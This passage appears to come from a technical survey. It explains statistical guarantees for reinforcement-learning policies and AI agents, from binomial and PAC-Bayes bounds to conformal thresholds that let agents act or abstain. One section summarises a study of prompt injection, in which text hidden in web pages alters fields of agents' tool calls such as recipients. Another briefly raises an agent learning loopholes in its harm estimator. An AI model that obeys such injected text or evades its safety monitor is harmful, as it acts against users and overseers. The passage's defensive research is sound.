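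The manufacturer freezes the policy, draws n hospitals at random from those where its carts will work, makes one run in each and records whether a violation occurred. The n outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so the concentration inequalities and the exact binomial bound apply. If 300 runs in 300 hospitals are all clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the violation rate in a new hospital.

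This bound needs no assumption about the network or the training method. Whether the policy is a network with a billion weights or a ten-line rule, its test results are a list of zeros and ones, and training could not have fitted it to hospitals that the manufacturer drew afterwards. The bound does depend on how the manufacturer draws the hospitals. If all 300 have wide modern corridors, the certificate does not cover old buildings.

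*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) brought this idea into reinforcement learning. Its algorithms train an agent on a set of environments and give probabilistic guarantees, for several definitions of safety, on unseen environments from the same distribution.

Robot engineers usually draw their environments from a simulator. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, bound four properties of a policy from simulated runs: its average cost, its failure probability, a quantile of its cost, and the average cost in the worst tail. The number of runs needed depends on which property the engineer wants to bound, but not on the number of joints or the physics of contact. To bound the cost that 99 percent of runs stay below, at δ = 0.05, she needs 299 runs and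 can use the highest cost among them as the bound. To bound the average cost of the worst 1 percent, she must know a maximum possible cost in advance, and the bound falls below that maximum only after about 15,000 runs. Without a known maximum, no finite number of runs is enough, because the sample can always miss a very rare failure with a very high cost.

Their proofs assume that the simulator reproduces the real randomness exactly and that the runs are independent. Vincent and colleagues concede that neither will ever hold exactly, and they offer a version that tolerates a stated amount of distribution shift. The user specifies the most by which the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one, α, and adds it to the bound. When the cost can take many values, α limits how far the real distribution's cumulative curve can fall below the simulated one.

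The cart's violation rate rises from 2.0 percent in quiet hours to 3.9 percent in visiting hours, so an exact bound computed from 1,000 quiet runs is false in visiting hours in about 97 percent of repetitions, even though δ is 0.05. Setting α = 0.02 brings the failure probability back to at most 5 percent and raises the typical bound from 2.9 to 4.9 percent. The value of α has to come from outside the theorem. Vincent and colleagues suggest using past experience or comparing simulated with real runs. But measuring such a difference to within 2 points by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 3,700 real runs, and with that many the hospital could bound the real rate directly.

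### Error within a hospital and error across hospitals

Most of the cost of collecting data lies in reaching each hospital, so the manufacturer would rather make many runs in each than just one. Suppose it makes 50 runs in each of 20 hospitals, and that 5 percent of all hospitals have floors so reflective that the cart breaks the rule on every run. There is a 36 percent chance that the sample includes none of these hospitals. All 1,000 runs are then clean, and an evaluator who treats them as independent reports a violation rate of at most 0.3 percent, although the true average is 5 percent.

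Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) handle the two sources of error separately in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. In their terms, each hospital is a task, meaning an environment with its own dynamics and rewards. The user sets a required performance B, for example that at least 95 percent of runs in a hospital are free of violations, and the theorem bounds the share of hospitals in which the policy meets B. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that Kostas and colleagues assumed the evaluator knows the policy's exact performance in each sampled task, whereas in practice it has to be estimated from runs.

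The method first computes a lower bound on performance in each of the n sampled tasks, each false with probability at most β. It then counts the tasks whose lower bound falls short of B; call that number k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of tasks in which the policy misses B is at most ε, where ε solves

Pr( Bin(n−k, 1−β) ≥ K ) − ( 1 − δ/(n+1) ) = Pr( Bin(n, ε) ≤ n−K ).

Bin(n, p) stands for the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability p. The first term is the probability that at least K of the n − k favourable bounds are true. After subtraction, the left side is the allowed failure probability that remains once false per-task bounds are accounted for. The right side is the probability that a sample of n tasks would contain at most n − K bad ones if a share ε of all tasks were bad. The evaluator may pick whichever K gives the smallest ε, and the n +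 1 comes from a union bound that accounts for this choice.

Suppose the manufacturer makes 1,000 runs in each of 200 hospitals, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, and every hospital clears the requirement. The equation gives an ε of about 7.1 percent. If the manufacturer knew each hospital's true rate, 200 successes would give 2.3 percent. Most of that gap comes from looseness in the proof. A bad hospital clears the requirement only if its own bound is false, which has probability at most β. So if a share S of hospitals is good, the share that clears the requirement is at most S + β(1 − S). By the exact binomial bound, 200 successes out of 200 put the share that clears above 97.7 percent, so S is also above that figure, to within β. If B is fixed in advance, this shorter argument reduces ε to 2.3 percent.

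Sampling error within each hospital still matters, because the policy's observed violation rate must be below B by some margin. A hospital with 20 violations in 1,000 runs gets an upper bound of 4.2 percent at β = 0.0001, so it passes if B is 5 percent and fails if B is 4 percent.

The resulting guarantee covers long-run averages in all but a share ε of hospitals, and a hospital that meets the requirement may still see violations in 5 percent of runs. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this suitable for a robot that stays in one warehouse. Where a single failure is unacceptable, as in a medical decision, they recommend bounding the outcome of the next run, for which the rule of one run per task applies again. In their tests on a grid world and three continuous-control environments, the certified share stayed below a reference computed from ten million runs. They averaged the certificates over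 ten repetitions, which is too few to check a failure probability of 1 percent.

### The best-looking of a hundred policies

All of these certificates require the policy to be chosen without looking at the test, but developers usually test several policies and keep the best.

Suppose a developer has 100 policies, each with a true violation rate of 5 percent, and tests each on its own 200 runs. A policy shows 10 violations on average, but the best of the hundred will most likely show 3 or 4, a rate of 1.5 to 2 percent. The exact bound at δ = 0.05 is 3.8 percent with 3 violations and 4.5 percent with 4, both below the true rate. The bound would be false 2.6 percent of the time for a policy chosen before testing, but 93 percent of the time for the policy with the fewest violations. The calculations are correct, but the theorem applies to a policy chosen before testing, and the developer chose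 this one because of its test results.

How much selection weakens the guarantee depends on how different the candidates are. Vincent and colleagues prove that if each of m bounds holds with probability 1 − δ, the bound on the selected candidate holds with probability at least (1 − δ)^m, and that the probability can fall to that level when the candidates are equally good. If the candidates' costs never overlap, the same candidate is always selected and selection doesn't weaken the guarantee. Since the developer doesn't know which case applies, the correction has to cover the worst one.

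The developer can repair this with a union bound, computing each of the 100 bounds with a failure probability of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. All of them, including the winner's, then hold together with probability at least 95 percent. With 3 violations in 200 runs, the bound becomes 6.8 percent, which is true. When each candidate has its own independent runs, Vincent and colleagues replace δ/m with the slightly larger 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). If all candidates face the same sampled environments, only δ/m is valid.

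They tested this on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand that has to turn an egg of unknown weight and friction. Each plan had 30 runs, and the bound on the 70 percent quantile of cost was supposed to hold 80 percent of the time. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound on the winning plan held less often than that, while the corrected bound reached the 80 percent rate. They also point to an earlier article on neural network controllers that discussed choosing the least risky controller but overlooked the correction.

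Splitting δ among m candidates only adds ln m to the ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's margin. This requires little extra data when the same log can be used to evaluate every candidate, but much more when each candidate needs its own runs. The table shows how much data is needed to certify a violation rate of at most 1 percent for a selected candidate with no observed violations.

| Candidates | Clean runs needed per candidate, δ = 0.05 | Total runs |
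|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 100 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 10,000 | 1,215 | 12 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 | 1.7 billion |

The other repair is to test the winner again, and only the winner, and compute the bound from the new runs. This keeps selection and evaluation separate, as Jiang and Li advise. The developer can use the full δ of 0.05, however many candidates there were. In the example, the winner will show about 10 violations in 200 new runs, since its luck in the first test does not carry over, and the bound is then 8.3 percent. For a policy with no violations in 200 runs, the second test gives a bound of 1.5 percent, while the union bound gives 3.7 percent.

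The second test takes runs that could have improved the selection, and the developer can use it only once. If the winner fails and the developer tests the runner-up, there are two chances to pass, and the developer has to divide δ between them.

When the list of candidates is fixed before the data are collected, the union bound needs to cover only that list. When a search reuses the same test runs and chooses each new candidate based on earlier results, the bound must cover every candidate the search could have reached. Suppose a program tests a policy, moves to one variant if the score is good and to another if it is bad, and repeats this for 20 rounds. It tests only 20 policies, but with different data it could have reached about a million, so the logarithm's argument is a million instead of 20. If the program reacts to exact scores instead of just good or bad, the number of possible paths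 is far larger.

Using fresh runs in every round avoids this problem, because each policy is then fixed before its runs begin. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the developer can divide δ equally among them. Otherwise, the developer can give round t a failure probability of δ/(t(t+1)). These probabilities sum to at most δ however long the search lasts.

### Bounds computed from the training data

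Training is an extreme form of adaptive search because every run in the data influences every weight. A bound computed from the training data must therefore account for all the policies that training could have returned. The classical approach is to use a uniform convergence theorem, which limits the gap between training score and true score for every policy in a class at once, including whichever one training returns.

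The crudest version of the bound uses the number of candidate policies. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11 million. With scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin below 1 only after 5.5 million independent runs, and a margin of 5 points requires 2.2 billion. Bounds that replace the count with finer measures of a class's richness have usually been vacuous for large networks too.

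Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that the problem may lie in uniform convergence itself. They constructed classification problems in which gradient descent, the standard training method, finds a classifier with a small true error. Yet for almost every such classifier, there is another typical data set on which it misclassifies nearly every example. Uniform convergence requires the gap between true error and error on the data to be small for all the classifiers on the same typical data set, so its bound is nearly vacuous even when the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent would return. This shows that shrinking the class does not always make the bound useful, though it does not prove that every network behaves this way.

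PAC-Bayes bounds charge each policy according to how surprising it was beforehand. Before seeing the data, the user picks a prior μ, a probability distribution over the network's weights. Training then produces another distribution ρ, called the posterior, and the agent draws its weights from ρ. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give the general form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

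average true loss ≤ average training loss + (1/κ) × ( KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ ).

Both averages run over weights drawn from ρ. KL(ρ‖μ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures how far training moved the distribution. The ln(1/δ) is the usual price of confidence. Ψ reflects how much the training loss fluctuates from sample to sample under the prior, and for m independent runs with losses between 0 and 1 it is at most κ²/(8m), with the same 8 as in Hoeffding's proof. The positive number κ balances the terms, and its best value turns the margin into roughly

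√( (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

If the prior gives equal weight to 100 policies and training picks one of them, KL is ln 100 and the bound reduces to the union bound. It improves on the union bound when training stays near the prior. For normal distributions with equal standard deviations, moving one weight by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005 to KL. Moving a million weights this far adds 5,000, and a margin of 5 percentage points then takes about a million runs instead of 2.2 billion.

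In reinforcement learning the steps within a run depend on each other. Zitouni and colleagues deal with this through the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the agent's state no longer reveals where it started. For T independent runs of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and R, the margin on the average return is

√( R² (1−γ^(2H)) / (T(1−γ²)) × τ × ( KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ) ) ).

The first factor is the total influence that single steps can have on the estimated return. It grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, whereas the data requirement of an earlier bound grew with the fourth power of the horizon. With R = 1, γ = 0.99, long runs, T = 1,000, KL = 100 and δ = 0.05, returns range from 0 to 100, and the margin is 7.2 for τ = 10, 23 for τ = 100 and 72 for τ = 1,000. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound that treats each run as one observation also gives a margin of about 23 and requires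 no mixing time. The new bound is therefore an improvement when the mixing time is shorter than the effective horizon of 100 steps.

Outside small models, τ is unknown. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards decays, and they keep the largest estimate so far. They warn that underestimating τ makes the certificate overconfident, and δ does not account for that error. Their theorem also assumes that importance-weighted rewards stay within the stated range, which they ensure by clipping large weights. When returns are non-negative, clipping can only lower the estimated return, so it does not invalidate the guarantee.

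Their algorithm, PB-SAC, uses the bound as a training objective and recomputes it every 20,000 steps on fresh runs. On simulated running robots it scored about as well as the standard method it builds on, and its certificates tightened as training went on. Each certificate has its own δ, so an engineer who trains for a million steps and keeps the policy with the best of fifty certificates is again selecting among candidates and needs the same correction. The certificate also applies to policies drawn at random from ρ, so it does not directly cover a robot that always runs the average weights.

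### What the bounds for language models cover

The largest networks with non-vacuous bounds from training data are language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use a compression bound. Its prior gives a model a probability of about 2^(−C), where C is the length in bits of the model's compressed file. With probability at least 1 − δ,

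true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Uniform guessing among 32,000 tokens has a loss of 15 bits, so a bound above 15 is vacuous. The term 2 ln C accounts for encoding the file's length. Δ is the range of the loss, which is infinite for a model that gives some token a probability of zero. The bound therefore applies to a smoothed model that mixes a share α of uniform guessing into every prediction. At α = 0.1, Δ is about 18 bits.

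Whether the bound is useful depends on the number of observations, m. Earlier work counted each document as one observation and obtained non-vacuous bounds only for small, heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues count each token instead. Tokens in a document are not independent, but the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero for any preceding text. The running sums of these differences form a martingale, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales.

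LLaMA2-70B has 70 billion weights. Compressed to 2 bits per weight, it takes 140 billion bits. The training set has 1.2 trillion tokens. The square root is then 0.20 and the margin is 3.6 bits, well below 15 bits. If the observations were documents of 1,000 tokens each, the margin would be 115 bits.

A token-level bound guarantees less than a document-level bound. A document-level bound covers the average prediction loss on new documents from the same source. The token-level bound covers the average loss when every context from the training data stays fixed and only the next token is drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing for new contexts. They argue that it is still informative, because many different tokens can follow most contexts, and a closely related quantity tracked the accuracy of GPT-2 models on other tasks.

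Neither kind bounds harmful behaviour. Prediction loss measures how well a model matches a text, and a model that predicts a dangerous recipe perfectly has a low loss on it. The loss is also an average over all tokens. If the model does as badly as possible on one token in a million, the average rises by 0.00002 bits, far too little to show in a margin of 3.6. In use, the model responds to prompts that people write and continues its own output, so both contexts and tokens come from a different source than the training text. Developers also usually train the model further before release. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA, which shows that dialogue training made next-token prediction worse but doesn't show whether it made the models safer.

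Even for prediction loss, a fresh test gives a tighter certificate. With 100,000 new documents from the same source, Hoeffding's margin for the smoothed model is 0.07 bits, one-fiftieth of the compression bound's margin. The training-data bounds help to explain why large models generalise, and are useful when no data can be held back. To bound harmful outputs, a developer would have to define them, sample prompts as they occur in use, and count how many lead to harmful outputs. This would give the certificate described at the start of this section, which depends on the sampling in the same way.

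## Theorems that decide when an agent may act

The certificates so far are for approving or rejecting a whole policy. A hospital whose policy is usually good but sometimes dangerous may prefer to keep it and block individual actions. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score. The agent carries out the action if the score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains, which can mean stopping, asking a person or trying something else. The first theorems below show how to choose the threshold from labelled cases. They assume nothing about the quality of the score, so the guarantee holds even if the score is poor, though the agent then abstains more often.

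### A threshold from 99 cases

Suppose software scores each manoeuvre a hospital cart proposes, and staff have labelled 99 past proposals as harmful. The hospital sorts the scores of those 99 and lets the cart carry out a new proposal only if it scores below the fifth smallest. The probability that the cart carries out the next harmful proposal is then at most 5 percent.

This follows from ranking the new proposal's score together with the other 99. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It is below the fifth smallest of the others only if its rank is between 1 and 5, which has probability 5/100. Ties can only lower this probability. With n other cases and their k-th smallest score as the threshold, the probability is at most k/(n+1).

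The argument needs no range, variance or margin for error. It is the core of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s to put error margins around predictions. For example, if software has estimated 99 distances to people, the 95th smallest of its errors can serve as the margin, and the next error has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it.

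Agents can easily violate the exchangeability assumption. The staff labelled proposals from runs in which nothing stopped the cart. Once the threshold stops the cart in some places, it meets different situations, and its later proposals may no longer resemble the labelled ones. Proposals from the same run also tend to be alike. The hospital can reduce both problems by collecting new cases with the threshold in place and using one proposal per run. Other methods adjust the threshold as conditions change.

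### Bounding the average or bounding the bad luck

Harms differ in size, and the hospital may have labelled all kinds of proposals instead of only harmful ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument to any loss that is at most B and never grows when the threshold becomes more cautious. Here the loss is the harm done if the agent acts, and zero if it abstains. Their method picks the most permissive threshold at which

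(total loss in the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted expected loss. The B stands in for the next case, as if that case were as bad as possible. With 99 proposals, yes-or-no harm and α = 0.05, the threshold may let through at most four harmful ones.

The proof compares the hospital's threshold with the most permissive threshold at which all n + 1 losses average at most α, which can be calculated only by someone who also knows the next case. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that second threshold is at most α. The hospital's threshold is at least as cautious, because it is calculated with the next case's loss set to its largest possible value, so the expected loss there is also at most α.

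The theorem bounds an average over all the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87 percent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it exceeded 10 percent in many individual splits, which the theorem permits.

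*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee, that the chosen threshold's true risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes the procedure. For each threshold on a fixed list, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that its risk is at least α. If the observed risk R is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value e^(−2n(α−R)²), an upper bound on the probability of observing a risk this low if the hypothesis is true. The evaluator keeps the thresholds for which the hypothesis is rejected after correcting for the number of tests.

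*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) avoids a correction for multiple tests by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test. That threshold does not depend on the data, so the probability that it passes is at most δ.

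For the cart, an exact binomial test at δ = 0.05 moves the threshold from the fifth smallest score to the second smallest.

| The cart acts if the score is below | Average share of harmful proposals carried out | Chance that the true share exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| the 5th smallest of 99 | 5% | 44% |
| the 2nd smallest of 99 | 2% | 3.9% |

With the Hoeffding p-value, 99 cases cannot certify any threshold at 5 percent, and even a clean record would take 600.

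Learn then Test needs independent cases, but it allows losses that rise and fall with the threshold. For conformal risk control, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B if the loss is not one-directional. This matters where abstaining is itself harmful, as when a cart stops in a doorway and blocks a stretcher. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two repairs that Angelopoulos and colleagues had proposed. The first replaces each case's loss with its worst value at that threshold or any more cautious one, which keeps the guarantee but can make the threshold very conservative. The second applies the same correction only to the average loss, which is less conservative, but the guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof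 into two steps: a one-directional loss makes the threshold stable when one case is added or removed, and stability gives the bound. A threshold that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a guarantee too.

### What the rate counts

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. One model scores each proposed action, and a calibrated threshold decides whether the agent carries it out. If the action is rejected, a second model recommends whether to abort, reconsider or ask the user. The formula bounds the probability, by a chosen level α, that a proposed action is harmful and the agent carries it out. Feng and colleagues also write that at α = 0.01 no more than 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful on average, which does not follow. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 100, of which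 10 are harmful, those 10 are 1 percent of the proposed actions but 10 percent of the actions carried out.

A user affected by the agent's actions cares about the second rate. Conformal risk control does not bound it directly, because a more cautious threshold may remove mostly harmless actions and so raise the share of harmful ones among those that remain. Learn then Test can bound it because it does not require the risk to move in only one direction as the threshold becomes more cautious.

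A low average violation rate can also hide a high rate for one dangerous kind of action. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study tool calls, the structured commands with which a language model sends an email or pays a bill. An attacker may hide text in a web page to change one field of the command, such as the recipient. If a type of field makes up a share p of all fields, a bound of α on the overall violation rate allows a rate of up to α/p for that type. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12 percent of fields in their data, so an overall limit of 1 percent allows a violation rate of about 8 percent for those fields. On InjecAgent, a set of test attacks, a controller with an overall limit of 10 percent had an overall violation rate of 2.9 percent, yet it let through every attacked field of this type.

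Rahman and colleagues prove that no controller can avoid this if it learns only from total losses. If all violations change the text of messages in one world and the recipients in another, but scores and totals are the same in both, the controller behaves identically in both. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 percent for recipients, it would have to hold the overall rate to 0.12 percent, even in the world where nobody attacks recipients.

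Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of field. With n labelled fields of a type, the lowest rate their method can certify is 1/(n+1), so a 1 percent limit requires at least 99 of them. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set, so they were pooled with other high-risk fields, and the pooled certificate does not bound the rate for credentials alone. The method also reduced task completion. When the controller rejected flagged calls in recorded runs, the agents completed 9.9 percent of their tasks, compared with 27.4 percent under an overall limit and 35.1 percent with no defence.

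Even the violation rate for one type of field depends on how often attacks occur. If attacks become ten times rarer, the rate drops to a tenth, although the controller stops the same share of them. Calibrating only on attacked fields removes this dependence, as the hospital did by calibrating only on harmful proposals.

### When a target forces the agent to abstain

An agent that never acts meets any limit on harmful actions, so a harm rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how much the agent still does. Feng and colleagues point out that suppressing execution makes a near-zero harm rate trivial to achieve. On their 150 harmful phone tasks, GPT-5 without a guard had a harm rate of 0.4 percent and a goal achievement rate of 37.5 percent, while CORA's rates were 4.4 and 79.8 percent.

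Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much abstention a target requires. The cases are language models that extract names from text, answer questions or fill in data records. Let μ be a model's average loss if it releases every output, and M the largest possible loss. Suppose it releases a share p, with an average loss of at most α, and withholds the remainder, whose loss is at most M. Then μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), which rearranges to

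share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

On one set of questions, the models were wrong 80 percent of the time on average. To reduce errors among released answers to 10 percent, they would have to withhold at least 78 percent of their answers, and withholding that few would require a score that ranks the answers almost perfectly. Lowering this minimum takes a more accurate model, not more calibration data. If the score is uninformative, released answers are wrong as often as withheld ones, and the only valid rule is to release nothing. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target. The most powerful of three statistical tests certified 80 of them, and the Hoeffding bound certified 51.

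A second impossibility result concerns feedback. Suppose the operator learns the outcomes of released outputs only, and conditions can change in any way at any time. Kotte proves that no rule that ever releases anything can then guarantee a bound on the loss among released outputs at every moment, because the operator would have to release outputs to discover that they had become worse. The result does not apply if the operator also checks the withheld outputs.

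### Checking the data as they arrive

The calibrations above use a sample size fixed beforehand, but people who run an agent watch its record and stop when they have seen enough. Bongers, of the Dutch institute CWI, explains the problem in *ERCIM News* (2026) with a player who compares a friend's strategy for a simple game with an untried one. The confidence intervals overlap, so the player collects more games and looks again. The sample size now depends on the results, so the stated error probability no longer applies. If the player computes a 95 percent normal interval after each of ten equal batches, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of batches grows.

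Dividing δ among the looks is valid but stricter than necessary. An e-process instead tracks the wealth of a bettor who bets against a hypothesis, here that a threshold is unsafe because at least a share α of the actions under it fail. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake w before each action. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + wα if the action succeeds and by 1 − w(1 − α) if it fails. If the threshold is unsafe, the expected multiplier is at most 1 at every step, whatever has happened before. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to whole sequences. At δ = 0.05, the hospital can accept the threshold as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however often it has looked.

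With α = 0.05, betting the highest possible stake brings the wealth to the required 20 after 59 clean actions, as many as the exact fixed-sample bound needs, but one failure reduces the wealth to zero. At half that stake, reaching 20 takes 116 clean actions. A failure then halves the wealth, and recovering the loss takes 27 more clean actions. The hospital can also bet against the claim that the threshold is safe. The separate wealth from this bet grows with each failure and triggers an alarm when it reaches 20.

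Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, run one such bet for each of 15 thresholds. Their method, CSA, is meant for a specialised language model that keeps learning while in use, such as a hospital's clinical assistant. A rule-based verifier checks the outputs for errors such as wrong doses. CSA applies the most permissive threshold whose bet has succeeded, and releases nothing until one has. Testing 15 thresholds and reserving part of δ for later restarts raises the wealth required at δ = 0.05 from 20 to about 490. Their formula also keeps the stakes low, so at α = 0.05 it takes about 2,240 clean outputs to reach that wealth.

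With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the theorem bounds the observed failure rate among released outputs at all times simultaneously. The bound is α plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of releases, so the rate can exceed α early on. The theorem assumes that the model changes only between rounds, that failures become more common as the score rises, and that conditions drift only within a known limit. It covers only failures that the verifier can detect.

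CSA also needs the verifier's verdict on withheld outputs, because otherwise it could gather no evidence before its first release. Khosravi and Huo describe the verdict as arriving before the decision to release, in which case an operator could withhold every output that fails. The threshold is useful where verdicts come later. In 480 replayed streams of questions, neither CSA nor conformal risk control exceeded the permitted rate, but conformal risk control released nothing in 26 of the 48 settings. CSA released nothing in 9 of 16 further settings with adversarially ordered data, although the abstract describes it as non-refusing in all 16.

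Bongers uses confidence sequences to estimate one policy's return from another policy's log. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with a stated probability. In a simulated grid game, ordinary intervals missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the cumulative miss rate of the confidence sequences stayed within the permitted error. These sequences are asymptotic, so their error probability is approximate and relies on large samples. Exact versions exist, but Bongers notes that their assumptions are often too restrictive for reinforcement learning. The full derivation is still in progress.

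### A cautious choice among hypotheses

Calibration bounds a rate over many cases. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead seek a bound on the probability that a particular action in a particular context does harm. They start with a list of hypotheses about the world, each of which has a prior weight and gives probabilities for observations and for harm. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave that observation a higher probability.

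Suppose three hypotheses about a manoeuvre have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and give probabilities of harm of 0.1, 1 and 60 percent. The weighted average is 0.8 percent, which looks acceptable, but if the third hypothesis is true, the real probability is 60 percent. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The average of the members' estimates can be lower than that member's, but the highest estimate cannot. The difficulty is deciding which hypotheses are still plausible enough to include.

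The rule ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If c is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is always among those kept. In that case, the highest probability of harm that the kept hypotheses assign to an action is always an upper bound on the true probability.

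The proof again uses Ville's inequality. Each observation multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by the probability which that hypothesis gave the observation, divided by the weighted average of the probabilities which all the hypotheses gave it. The inverse weight is multiplied by the inverse of this ratio, which averages at most 1 when the true hypothesis generates the data. The inverse weight therefore behaves like a bettor's wealth in a game that does not favour the bettor, and the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight always stays above δ times its prior value. The observations may depend on each other and on the agent's earlier actions.

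For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and harm probability gives an upper bound on the true harm probability. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

Both results require that the true hypothesis is on the list with a positive prior weight. For the first, the user also needs a lower limit on that weight to set c. If the limit is one in a million and δ is 0.05, c must be below 0.00000005, and a hypothesis with a weight of one in ten million can then block an action. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, neither theorem bounds the real probability of harm. With independent data, the weights still move to the listed hypotheses that best predict the observations, but such a hypothesis can be wrong about a harm that has never occurred. For an agent working in a hospital or on a phone,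 a true hypothesis would have to give the right probabilities for everything the agent observes, including what people do. Bengio and colleagues include removing this requirement among their open problems.

The rule was tested in a simulated game with ten actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion. The 1,024 possible reward patterns had equal prior weights and included the true pattern by construction. For δ = 0.05, the theorem requires c to be below about 0.00005. With c close to zero, the rule blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. With c close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, explosions were frequent, and its estimates of harm were usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 50 percent.

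A computer can calculate every weight exactly in a game this small. For a realistic list, Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate the weights, but the theorem does not cover the network's errors. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

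## Theorems on when a small error does not give safety

The guarantees so far use a small error in an estimate to bound return or harm. Doing so can require more data than anyone could collect, and sometimes no amount of data is enough. Large state spaces and long horizons cause problems even when the rewards are correct. Other problems arise when the agent optimizes a reward learned from examples.

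### Too many situations to visit

Suppose the manufacturer has no finished policy and wants an algorithm that finds one within ε of the best achievable return, in any environment with S states, A actions and H steps per run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that about

S·A·H³ / ε²

runs are enough, leaving out constants and logarithms. The rate is minimax, meaning that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst environment. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a full proof of that lower limit.

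With a million states, 10 actions, 100 steps and a tolerance of 10 percent of the maximum return, the formula gives 10¹¹ runs. Only twenty yes-or-no facts about a hospital, such as which doors are open, are enough to produce about a million states. Each further fact doubles the number of states, S, and the number of runs.

The lower limit comes from an environment built like a combination lock. The agent chooses how long to wait, then walks down a branching tree to one of many end points and takes an action there. With all but one combination of moment, end point and action, it has a one-half probability of reaching a good state, which pays 1 per step until the run ends. The remaining combination has a higher probability, but the agent does not know which one it is. With 13 possible moments, a million end points and 10 actions, there are 130 million combinations. If the right one succeeds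 75 percent of the time, an agent that misses it loses 20 points of return. For these numbers and δ = 0.05, the proof gives at least nine tries per combination on average, or about 1.2 billion runs.

So the formula's 10¹¹ is only a rough guide. The upper bound of Zhang and colleagues contains a logarithm to the fifth power, which exceeds a billion here, so their theorem guarantees only that about 10²⁰ runs are enough, even if the unstated constant is 1. Their bound is still a large advance. Ignoring logarithms, the best earlier bound in their comparison gives 10¹⁴ runs for this example instead of 10¹¹, because the earlier algorithms reached the optimal rate only after a very long initial phase.

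These numbers are for finding a good policy. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 185 runs are enough to measure the return of one finished policy to within the same 10 points at δ = 0.05, whatever the number of states. Dimension is therefore a much greater obstacle to guaranteeing what a learning algorithm will deliver than to certifying a policy that can be tested.

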